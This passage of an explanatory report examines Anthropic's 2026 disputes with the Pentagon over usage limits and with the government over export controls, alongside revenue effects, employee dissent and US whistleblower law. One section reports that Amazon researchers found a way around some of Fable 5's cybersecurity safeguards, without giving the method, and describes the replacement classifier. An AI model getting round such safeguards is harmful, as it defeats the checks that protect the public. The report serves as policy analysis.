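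Anthropic's dispute may have made bargaining harder for companies that signed later. Each new supplier reduced what the Pentagon would lose if talks with the next one failed, and every company could see what had happened to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could defend its agreement by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing. Harder bargaining would help explain why Google accepted looser terms in April than OpenAI had in February and March. But Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance the year before, so it may not have asked for much.

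Warren cited a *New York Times* report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements with other companies would push Anthropic to accept any lawful use. She asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic in February. If it had, the quieter companies would have got better terms, either because they were quiet or because they were more useful to the Pentagon by then. If it had not, they accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

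The quieter companies did better as suppliers. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Anthropic's second dispute

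On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government imposed export controls on both models, restricting foreigners' access to them. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

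The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do everything that Fable had done in the report. It complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding in its first public statement. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop companies from releasing new models (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

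David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the government had told Anthropic about the weakness and about a Chinese group's access to Fable, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. His account comes from a Tom's Hardware report summarized by aicatalog.pages.dev. Anthropic replied that the weakness was not serious. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

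Other officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable without waiting for a government clearinghouse to review it. The review system was not yet fully in place, according to Developments Today's *Government Pressure Meets the Limits of Model Security*, so Anthropic had no established procedure to follow. But the officials reasonably worried about letting a developer judge its own product. A company that has just launched a model has a strong commercial reason to rate a flaw as minor, and Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious such flaws are.

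If Sacks is right that Amodei refused a request before June 12, keeping that refusal private did not protect Anthropic. The government imposed a much broader restriction than a customer could have.

### How the controls were lifted

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

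On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse;
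- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar account in a letter to Anthropic. According to DW, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

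Anthropic got its products back, and the government got a stronger safeguard and earlier access to future models. Some of Anthropic's commitments extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. But Lutnick's warning makes it risky for Anthropic to abandon them, even though the industry standard is supposed to be voluntary. Anthropic asked for codified rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would also limit officials' freedom to single out one company.

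### Why June was different

Anthropic announced the June order and publicly disagreed with it on the first day, so its approach was not entirely quiet. The main difference from February was that Anthropic complied while it negotiated and offered concessions. The quick settlement is therefore better evidence that cooperation helps than that secrecy does.

Anthropic also had little choice in June. A regulator had barred it from supplying foreigners, which in practice stopped all sales of its best models. In February, by contrast, a customer had wanted new contract terms, which Anthropic could legally refuse. Losing sales of its best models would probably have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon agreement. Bove notes that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could shut off its models.

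The government's demand was also easier to accept. Officials wanted Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard, whereas the Pentagon had wanted it to give up two limits. Engineers could build a classifier and measure how often it worked, but a classifier could not have settled whether the Pentagon or its supplier should decide if lawful surveillance is acceptable.

The political setting had changed as well. By then, Judge Lin had suspended most of the February penalties, and Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with several agencies on the administration's approach to AI security. Officials also had their own reasons to settle quickly, since the government wanted people to use the model and the June 26 approval covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

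OpenAI's experience that month suggests the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. OpenAI avoided the kind of order that Anthropic received, which could suggest that agreeing early was wiser. But OpenAI was deciding how to launch a new model after watching the government shut down a competitor's, while Anthropic had to decide whether to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

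## What did Anthropic's public stand change, and what did it cost?

Anthropic kept its two usage limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation in February, Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It was still fighting the designation in court in November. The Pentagon took more than six months to move most of its work to other companies' models, and it used Claude in a war during that time.

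### How long did the military keep using Claude?

Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on February 27, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Military and national security platforms already relied on it widely, according to Fortune (2026). The war with Iran began on February 28, and the military used Claude in that campaign, as it had in Venezuela, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

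Hegseth later made the break sound quicker than it was. On June 14 he wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever" three months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced the next day that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, so up to a third still depended on them. Parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, even had access to Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had released on June 9. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they lost that access later in the month.

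On September 10, two weeks after Trump's six-month deadline, a tenth of the Pentagon's classified work still had to move off Claude. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Palantir's work, including the Maven platform, which helps select targets, had moved "months ago". Maven therefore probably stopped using Claude well before the rest of the classified networks did.

The slow removal is hard to reconcile with the reason for the designation. In its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Officials could answer that removing a model from working systems during a war might endanger troops more than keeping it would. That is a sensible reason for a gradual phase-out, but it also implies that they thought the risk of sabotage was low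 enough to accept during months of combat.

### Did the disputed uses become harder?

In February, the only model working in the military's classified systems came with a ban on the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. By September, the Pentagon could choose among several models there, including Grok, which has no known limit on either use. The military's contracts now give it more freedom to use AI for these purposes than it had before the dispute, but it may not have used any model for either one.

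Anthropic's refusal didn't cause most of this change. In January, Hegseth had ordered any-lawful-use terms for every supplier, and xAI accepted them before the talks with Anthropic collapsed. If Anthropic had given in, Claude would have become available for both uses too. Its refusal withheld one model, which mattered most in the months before the replacements were ready.

The dispute sped up a lasting shift at the Pentagon toward using several AI suppliers. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading developer changes so often. In June, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Michael would probably have brought in more suppliers anyway, but losing Anthropic forced him to do it quickly. The next developer that objects to a military use will have less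 leverage than Anthropic had, since the Pentagon can move the work to a model it already runs.

Comments from two officials leave it unclear whether the military lost anything in quality, because neither is a fair test of one model against another. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the failed negotiations and so had a reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which could not yet build agents or work inside an email inbox.

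### What changed in contracts and law?

The clearest policy gain was OpenAI's March amendment to its Pentagon contract, which covered the purchased data that Amodei had been warning about in public. The amendment binds the Pentagon only when it uses OpenAI's models, so officials who found it inconvenient could use Grok instead.

Under Trump's national security memorandum in June, a developer that took the same stand as Anthropic would risk losing business with every national security agency. If the memorandum was partly a response to the dispute, Anthropic's stand made conditions worse for other suppliers with similar objections.

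The civilian government's rules improved from the industry's point of view, but through comments on a draft rather than Anthropic's public stand. GSA narrowed its proposed licence after companies commented. The revision dealt with how far the government's rights extend beyond a particular contract, and did not settle whether a developer may forbid the use of its AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

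Only Congress could restrict the purchase of Americans' data for every agency and supplier at once. When Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology, he was in effect arguing for a new statute. But when Google signed its Pentagon agreement in April, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI. The dispute did give members of Congress a specific issue to raise, and Senator Warren raised it in her letter to Hegseth.

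### Who took Anthropic's side?

Publicity brought Anthropic allies very quickly. Anthropic sued on March 9. By March 17, the D.C. Circuit's docket listed supporting briefs from a wide range of people and groups:

- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity;
- former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials;
- 149 former judges;
- civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and EFF;
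- technology trade associations, investors and Catholic theologians.

Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer who had questioned OpenAI's contract, filed one too. If Anthropic had kept the dispute quiet, most of these people would not have known there was anything to support.

Their briefs did not win the case in Washington, and they are weaker evidence of opinion on the two usage limits than their number suggests. A trade association whose members sell to the government has good reason to oppose a penalty that could fall on any of them, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons. The OpenAI and Google employees are more interesting because their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

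Anthropic may also have found some sympathy inside the administration by the autumn. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described officials as "not entirely aligned" on the company, though the Pentagon kept its blacklist in place. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had settled the export control dispute with Anthropic in June, so his attitude may reflect the company's cooperation then more than its public refusal in February.

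### What did Anthropic lose in sales?

The Pentagon agreement could have paid Anthropic at most $100 million a year, a small fraction of its revenue. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Anthropic's annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $65 billion by July 2026.

Hegseth's boycott threatened far more than the agreement. Within days, some defence technology companies told their staff to stop using Claude. In Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies with Pentagon business had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. He said companies with large defence contracts interpret such requirements very strictly. The companies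 acted before any court had decided what Hegseth could lawfully demand.

In its March motion, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges called this a "relatively contained" financial risk. Comparing the possible losses with the company's size makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile. The table's first row shows the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year, and the other two are invented examples of losses in the range Anthropic described.

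| Sales lost in a year | Share of a $9 billion run rate | Share of a $65 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| $2 billion | 22% | 3.1% |

A $2 billion loss would have been serious for Anthropic at the start of the year but fairly minor by July. The judges ruled in April, when the company's run rate was probably between its levels at those two times. They were also weighing the harm to one company against the risk of interfering in a war, so "contained" harm was not necessarily small.

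Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate of its possible losses in March, because a company seeking an emergency order must persuade judges that waiting will seriously harm it. Much of the harm had also not yet happened. Judge Lin suspended the boycott on March 26, which let defence contractors resume using Claude in their unrelated business, and some of the feared cancellations may never have happened.

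Anthropic warned again in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events," as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. For example, a contractor might want the right to cancel if the Pentagon widened its exclusion of Anthropic.

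Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding a risk, and Anthropic's run to about 94 pages. Because the warnings use the word "may" and give no estimates, readers can't tell from them whether the dispute had cost a great deal by October or almost nothing.

### Why fast growth doesn't settle the question

The rise in Anthropic's revenue doesn't show whether the dispute helped or harmed the company, because demand for AI was rising quickly and Anthropic released new models during the same months. If the dispute reduced sales by 5 percent, the July run rate would have been about $68 billion without it, instead of $65 billion. If it raised sales by 5 percent, the figure without it would have been about $62 billion. Revenue would have grown roughly sevenfold in seven months in all of these cases, so nobody could detect an effect of this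 size from the total.

The figures are also uncertain. Weiss Ratings warned that Anthropic appeared to count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its competitors counted only their own share. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison, although it doesn't explain the growth.

Customer retention is a better test for damage. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, estimated in June that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about 40 percent more in total, even after accounting for those who had left. It counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. But the overall increase can hide departures. If one of ten equal customers left and the other nine increased their spending by 56 percent, the total would still rise by 40 percent. PitchBook also lacked the detailed data that would show which customers had left.

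The best evidence would come from Anthropic's own records, which the company could use to compare customers that sell to the Pentagon with similar customers that don't. If the boycott caused the damage, spending by the first group should have fallen behind the second group's after February 27 and partly recovered after Lin's injunction. The comparison would still miss companies that considered Claude but chose something else.

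### How much was the goodwill worth?

Amodei told staff that Anthropic had reached second place in the App Store, so evidently many people downloaded Claude around the time of the break. App Store rankings compare apps by recent downloads, so they don't show how many of the new users stayed or how many paid.

PitchBook estimated that businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so even a lasting rise in individual subscriptions would have had a limited effect. If sales to everyone else rose by a quarter, total revenue would increase by only about 5 percent. Some business customers may have trusted Anthropic more after seeing it refuse a powerful buyer, while others may have worried about depending on a company that the government was trying to punish.

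People may have downloaded Claude without approving of Anthropic's stand. The dispute kept Claude in the news for weeks, and some of the coverage promoted it well, since officials praised Claude even while they threatened Anthropic. Someone who had never heard of Claude might have tried it just because the Pentagon found it so hard to replace.

Goodwill among engineers could matter more to Anthropic than downloads, since AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Some OpenAI and Google employees sympathized with Anthropic enough to support it publicly in their brief. That doesn't mean they would leave their jobs to join it, and anyone who did move might have been attracted by the company's growth or its forthcoming share sale.

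### Political exposure

The dispute also left Anthropic with enemies whose power extends beyond contracts. The company told investors in its prospectus that its executives' statements and its policy work had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might continue to do so. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences that include investigations, rules that officials apply to Anthropic but not to its rivals, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Visa refusals could undo some of the hiring advantage that the company's stand may have earned.

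Some of the pressure on Anthropic was not directly related to the Pentagon. The company also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and the risk of antitrust scrutiny over its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Regulators might have looked into a company with its size and partnerships anyway. Anthropic had also argued for AI regulation and backed political groups, which would have annoyed some officials even if it had accepted all of the Pentagon's terms. Still, the quarrel was plainly not over, as Trump mocked Amodei on Truth Social in September as a "perfect little angel".

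Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, and its new shareholders will have little power to stop it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that will generally choose a majority of the board. The founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who think the quarrel with the government costs too much can sell their shares, which Hirschman calls exit, but they will have little of the influence he calls voice.

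## What do resignations and whistleblowing add?

When a company accepts a government's terms, some of its employees may still object. They can argue with their managers, resign, or tell outsiders what they know. At OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, staff objected far more openly than executives did.

### How each one exerts pressure

A resignation is persuasive partly because the employee gives something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His willingness to lose so much money gave outsiders more reason to believe his warnings.

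The company also loses the person's skills, which matters most when the disputed work depends on them and few others could do the job. An engineer who maintains the classified version of a model has more leverage than an equally senior colleague on an unrelated team.

But a resignation also removes a dissenter. Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most may leave first. Suppose 20 engineers work on a military product and eight of them object to a new contract. If six of the eight resign and the company hires replacements who accept the contract, objectors fall from 40 percent of the team to 10 percent. Managers will face less resistance in the next dispute.

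Whistleblowers can supply facts that outsiders lack. Mark Klein's account of the secret room at AT&T and Edward Snowden's documents gave people evidence they could use in court. Staff who sign a petition without revealing anything new can only show how strongly they feel.

A joint letter spreads the risk of dismissal among its signatories. Suppose a company would dismiss ten signatories but no more, because losing more would disrupt its work. Each person's risk is 20 percent if 50 people sign and about 1 percent if 900 do. The lower risk makes it easier to recruit signatories, but also makes each signature weaker evidence of conviction.

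### Caitlin Kalinowski leaves OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on March 7, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had signed its Pentagon agreement eight days earlier. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

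Her main complaint was about process. She thought OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its guardrails well enough, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She also expressed "deep respect" for Altman, who had admitted that the rollout looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*.

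OpenAI kept the agreement and played down her role. In a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), the company said she handled hardware and operations within the robotics division but did not lead the division or work as a researcher.

The resignation had no visible effect on the contract. OpenAI had announced its extra surveillance terms five days earlier, so her departure can't have caused them, though she may have argued for changes before she left. The Pentagon did not depend on her work, and she revealed nothing new about the agreement.

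She did prompt OpenAI to state its position in unusually simple terms. A spokesperson told reporters that its red lines were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". OpenAI's published weapons clause was narrower, since it applied only where law or policy required human control. If OpenAI later helps build an autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy allows, critics can quote the spokesperson's broader promise.

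### Employees who backed a rival

In the last days of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A joint refusal would have made Anthropic harder to replace.

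The letter gained signatories quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, about half of whom gave their names. By March 10 there were nearly 900 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to apply Anthropic's two limits to its Gemini models.

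The letter did not achieve its main aim. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on the campaign on February 27. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the same day, and Google signed in April. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues felt Google's deal fundamentally clashed with the lab's values, but the deal stood. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would still have had xAI, which had accepted its terms before the letter appeared.

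Staff pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to seek its surveillance amendment on March 2. But users, lawyers and journalists were also criticizing OpenAI that weekend, so it is unknown how much the staff pressure contributed.

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief in its support, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Dean was among them. They warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, reported that they also argued that the limits developers set are an important safeguard where public law sets none.

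The employees' brief had some influence in California. When Judge Lin weighed the public interest in March, she cited its warning that the penalties could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. But she had already found Anthropic likely to win on several legal grounds, so the brief probably did not change the result.

Neither employer appears to have punished anyone for signing. The employees were criticizing the government's treatment of a competitor, which challenged their managers less than a protest against their own company's contract would have.

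### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On August 6, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of civilians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to Amnesty International, the system collected and analysed millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

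Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms already prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report (Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025)).

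Staff protests continued during the review. In late August, Microsoft dismissed four employees, including two who had joined a sit-in at Smith's office, after demonstrations at its headquarters. It had also dismissed protesters in 2024 and earlier in 2025. Microsoft said the August dismissals were for serious breaches of company policy, and cited the occupation of the office. An employer can reasonably forbid staff to occupy an executive's office whatever their cause, but the dismissals showed other employees that they might lose their jobs if they protested openly.

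The disclosure probably did more than the protests to change Microsoft's decision. Employees had objected for more than a year without ending the unit's access, but Microsoft acted within about seven weeks of the article. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its customer privacy commitments. The protests may still have made the article harder to ignore, and some employees may have helped the reporters.

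Microsoft's decision had a limited effect on the surveillance. Within days of the article, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry.

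### What the law protects

The US has no single law that protects whistleblowers at private companies. Four measures, one of them still a bill, could matter to an employee of an AI developer.

| Measure | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Staff of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors | Lawbreaking, gross waste, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a contract, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts and company investigators |
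| California's SB 53 | Staff at advanced AI developers who handle serious safety risks | Dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Staff of AI companies | Lawbreaking, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Government authorities, Congress and managers |
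| Intelligence whistleblower law of 1998 | Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | An "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of the law | An inspector general, and then Congress's intelligence committees |

None of these measures protects someone who goes to the press.

The defence-contractor law lets an employee who suffers retaliation complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and, if that fails, sue the employer. But it excludes disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies such as the NSA. It also refers to contracts and grants, so it may not cover the "Other Transaction" agreements that the Pentagon often uses for AI.

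The House was due to vote on November 30, 2026 on a bill to strengthen contractors' whistleblower protections (Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026)), but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present (Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026)).

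California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers little help in disputes over lawful government use. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An engineer who feared that a lawful military use of her employer's model would kill hundreds of people could not rely on this part of the Act. An older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but it would cover her only if she suspected the use was illegal.

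Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well as employees. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had passed neither version when they wrote in August.

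The bill's danger standard would help an employee who believed that a model was too unreliable to control weapons, even if no law forbade that use. It would do less for someone worried about bulk analysis of Americans' data, because a lawful surveillance programme can invade privacy without endangering health, safety or national security.

Another bill, introduced in October 2026, would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)). It might help an employee who knew that a developer had misled consumers about its safeguards, but not one who simply disliked a contract.

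The lawful routes for classified information are much narrower. Under the 1998 law, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent concern appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee can approach the committees directly if the inspector general does not forward the complaint, but must follow the agency's security instructions. The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and officials would probably describe an objection to lawful surveillance that way.

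Giving classified information to a reporter can be a crime, and US courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. An employee who does this could also lose their security clearance. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that judges should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch, so an employee who suspects retaliation has little chance of overturning one in court.

European Union law gives whistleblowers more protection in ordinary cases. Employees can report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act, internally or directly to an authority. They can sometimes go public, for instance if the authority fails to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But the whistleblower rules do not override national protections for classified information, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee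 who objects to a classified contract therefore gains little from either law.

### What research says about whistleblowers

In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales investigated who exposes corporate fraud. They began with shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets, over alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. After they removed cases that looked frivolous, such as those courts had dismissed, 216 remained. They then searched news reports and legal records to find out who had first exposed each fraud.

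Employees exposed 17 percent of the detected cases, compared with 13 percent for the media, 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. They exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, but only 14 percent in other industries. In health care, the government is a major customer, and insiders can often claim a share of what it recovers. Health care may differ in other ways too, such as how easily staff can spot a false bill.

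The sample can't show how often whistleblowing succeeds, because it contains only frauds that somebody exposed. In later work, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The sample would leave out employees who spoke up and failed, and those who persuaded their managers to fix a problem privately.

The findings about information probably apply to AI contracts, since an engineer who works on a classified system may know about a disputed use long before any journalist or legislator does. The personal risks probably apply too, and may be greater for people whose jobs depend on a security clearance.

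The evidence is much less informative about whether a disclosure would stop a lawful government use. Proof of fraud gives prosecutors and shareholders grounds to act, but proof that the Pentagon is lawfully analysing purchased data obliges no authority to intervene, so any change depends on politicians, executives or public opinion. The whistleblower would also receive no financial reward, because the reward comes from money the government lost through deceit, and a government that received the surveillance tool it ordered has not lost any.

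People can't always tell at the time whether conduct is unlawful or merely disputed. Officials treated the NSA's bulk collection of call records as lawful until Snowden's disclosure let opponents challenge the program in court.

### Which channel should an insider try first?

Organisations that support whistleblowers, such as the Government Accountability Project, commonly urge people to consult an experienced lawyer before they tell anyone else. The usual cautious order after that is to report within the company, then approach an inspector general or Congress, and consider the press last. An adviser may recommend a different order if the company is likely to destroy evidence or if the law protects only reports to a particular authority.

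Reporting internally exposes the employee to the least legal risk and lets managers correct a mistake. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel. Some evidence suggests that such channels help. In a 2020 study of internal reporting systems, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. But better-run companies may attract more reports, so the reports may not have caused the difference.

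An internal report can warn managers without changing their minds. If they negotiated the disputed contract themselves, they already know what it says. A company may also find a reason to dismiss the person who complained. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argued that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking.

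An inspector general can see classified documents and question officials, which few lawyers or journalists can do. But the office can usually do little about a lawful policy, and its independence is in doubt. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In June 2026 many House Democrats opposed an anti-fraud bill partly because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general, according to *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026).

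Congress is better placed to deal with a lawful use because it can change the law. Its members may still be unable to tell the public what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the NSA's bulk collection of call records before Snowden revealed it, but secrecy rules allowed him only to hint at it. Members who support a programme may also do nothing, which is a legitimate political choice even if it disappoints the employee.

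The press can act on a policy objection when every official channel is closed to it. But an employee who goes to the press may have seen only part of an operation and misjudged it, or may reveal methods that an enemy can use. Officials can also fairly object that a person who leaks classified information overrides decisions by elected leaders and judges. Some disclosures avoid most of these problems. For example, an employee could discuss an unclassified contract clause without revealing any military operation, though the company might still sue for breach of confidentiality.

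## Should a company limit what a government may lawfully do?

Officials say that a company overrides elected leaders when it limits how the armed forces may use its product, and they make a similar complaint about employees who leak secrets. Unlike a supplier, the president and Congress answer to voters for what the military does. Anthropic's supporters reply that a seller may choose its terms and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

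### Why elected officials should decide

Shortly before Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, Pentagon CTO Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations. He said it was "not democratic" for one company to dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He said the country already had robust surveillance laws and the Pentagon had years of regulations on autonomous weapons. He also wanted safeguards, but ones "tuned for military applications".

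His argument applies whether or not Anthropic's limits are wise. Suppose a supplier's owners opposed one of America's alliances and wrote a contract that forbade using their model to defend that ally. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would say that voters should decide which allies to defend. But if Amodei may put his values into a military contract, those owners may do the same.

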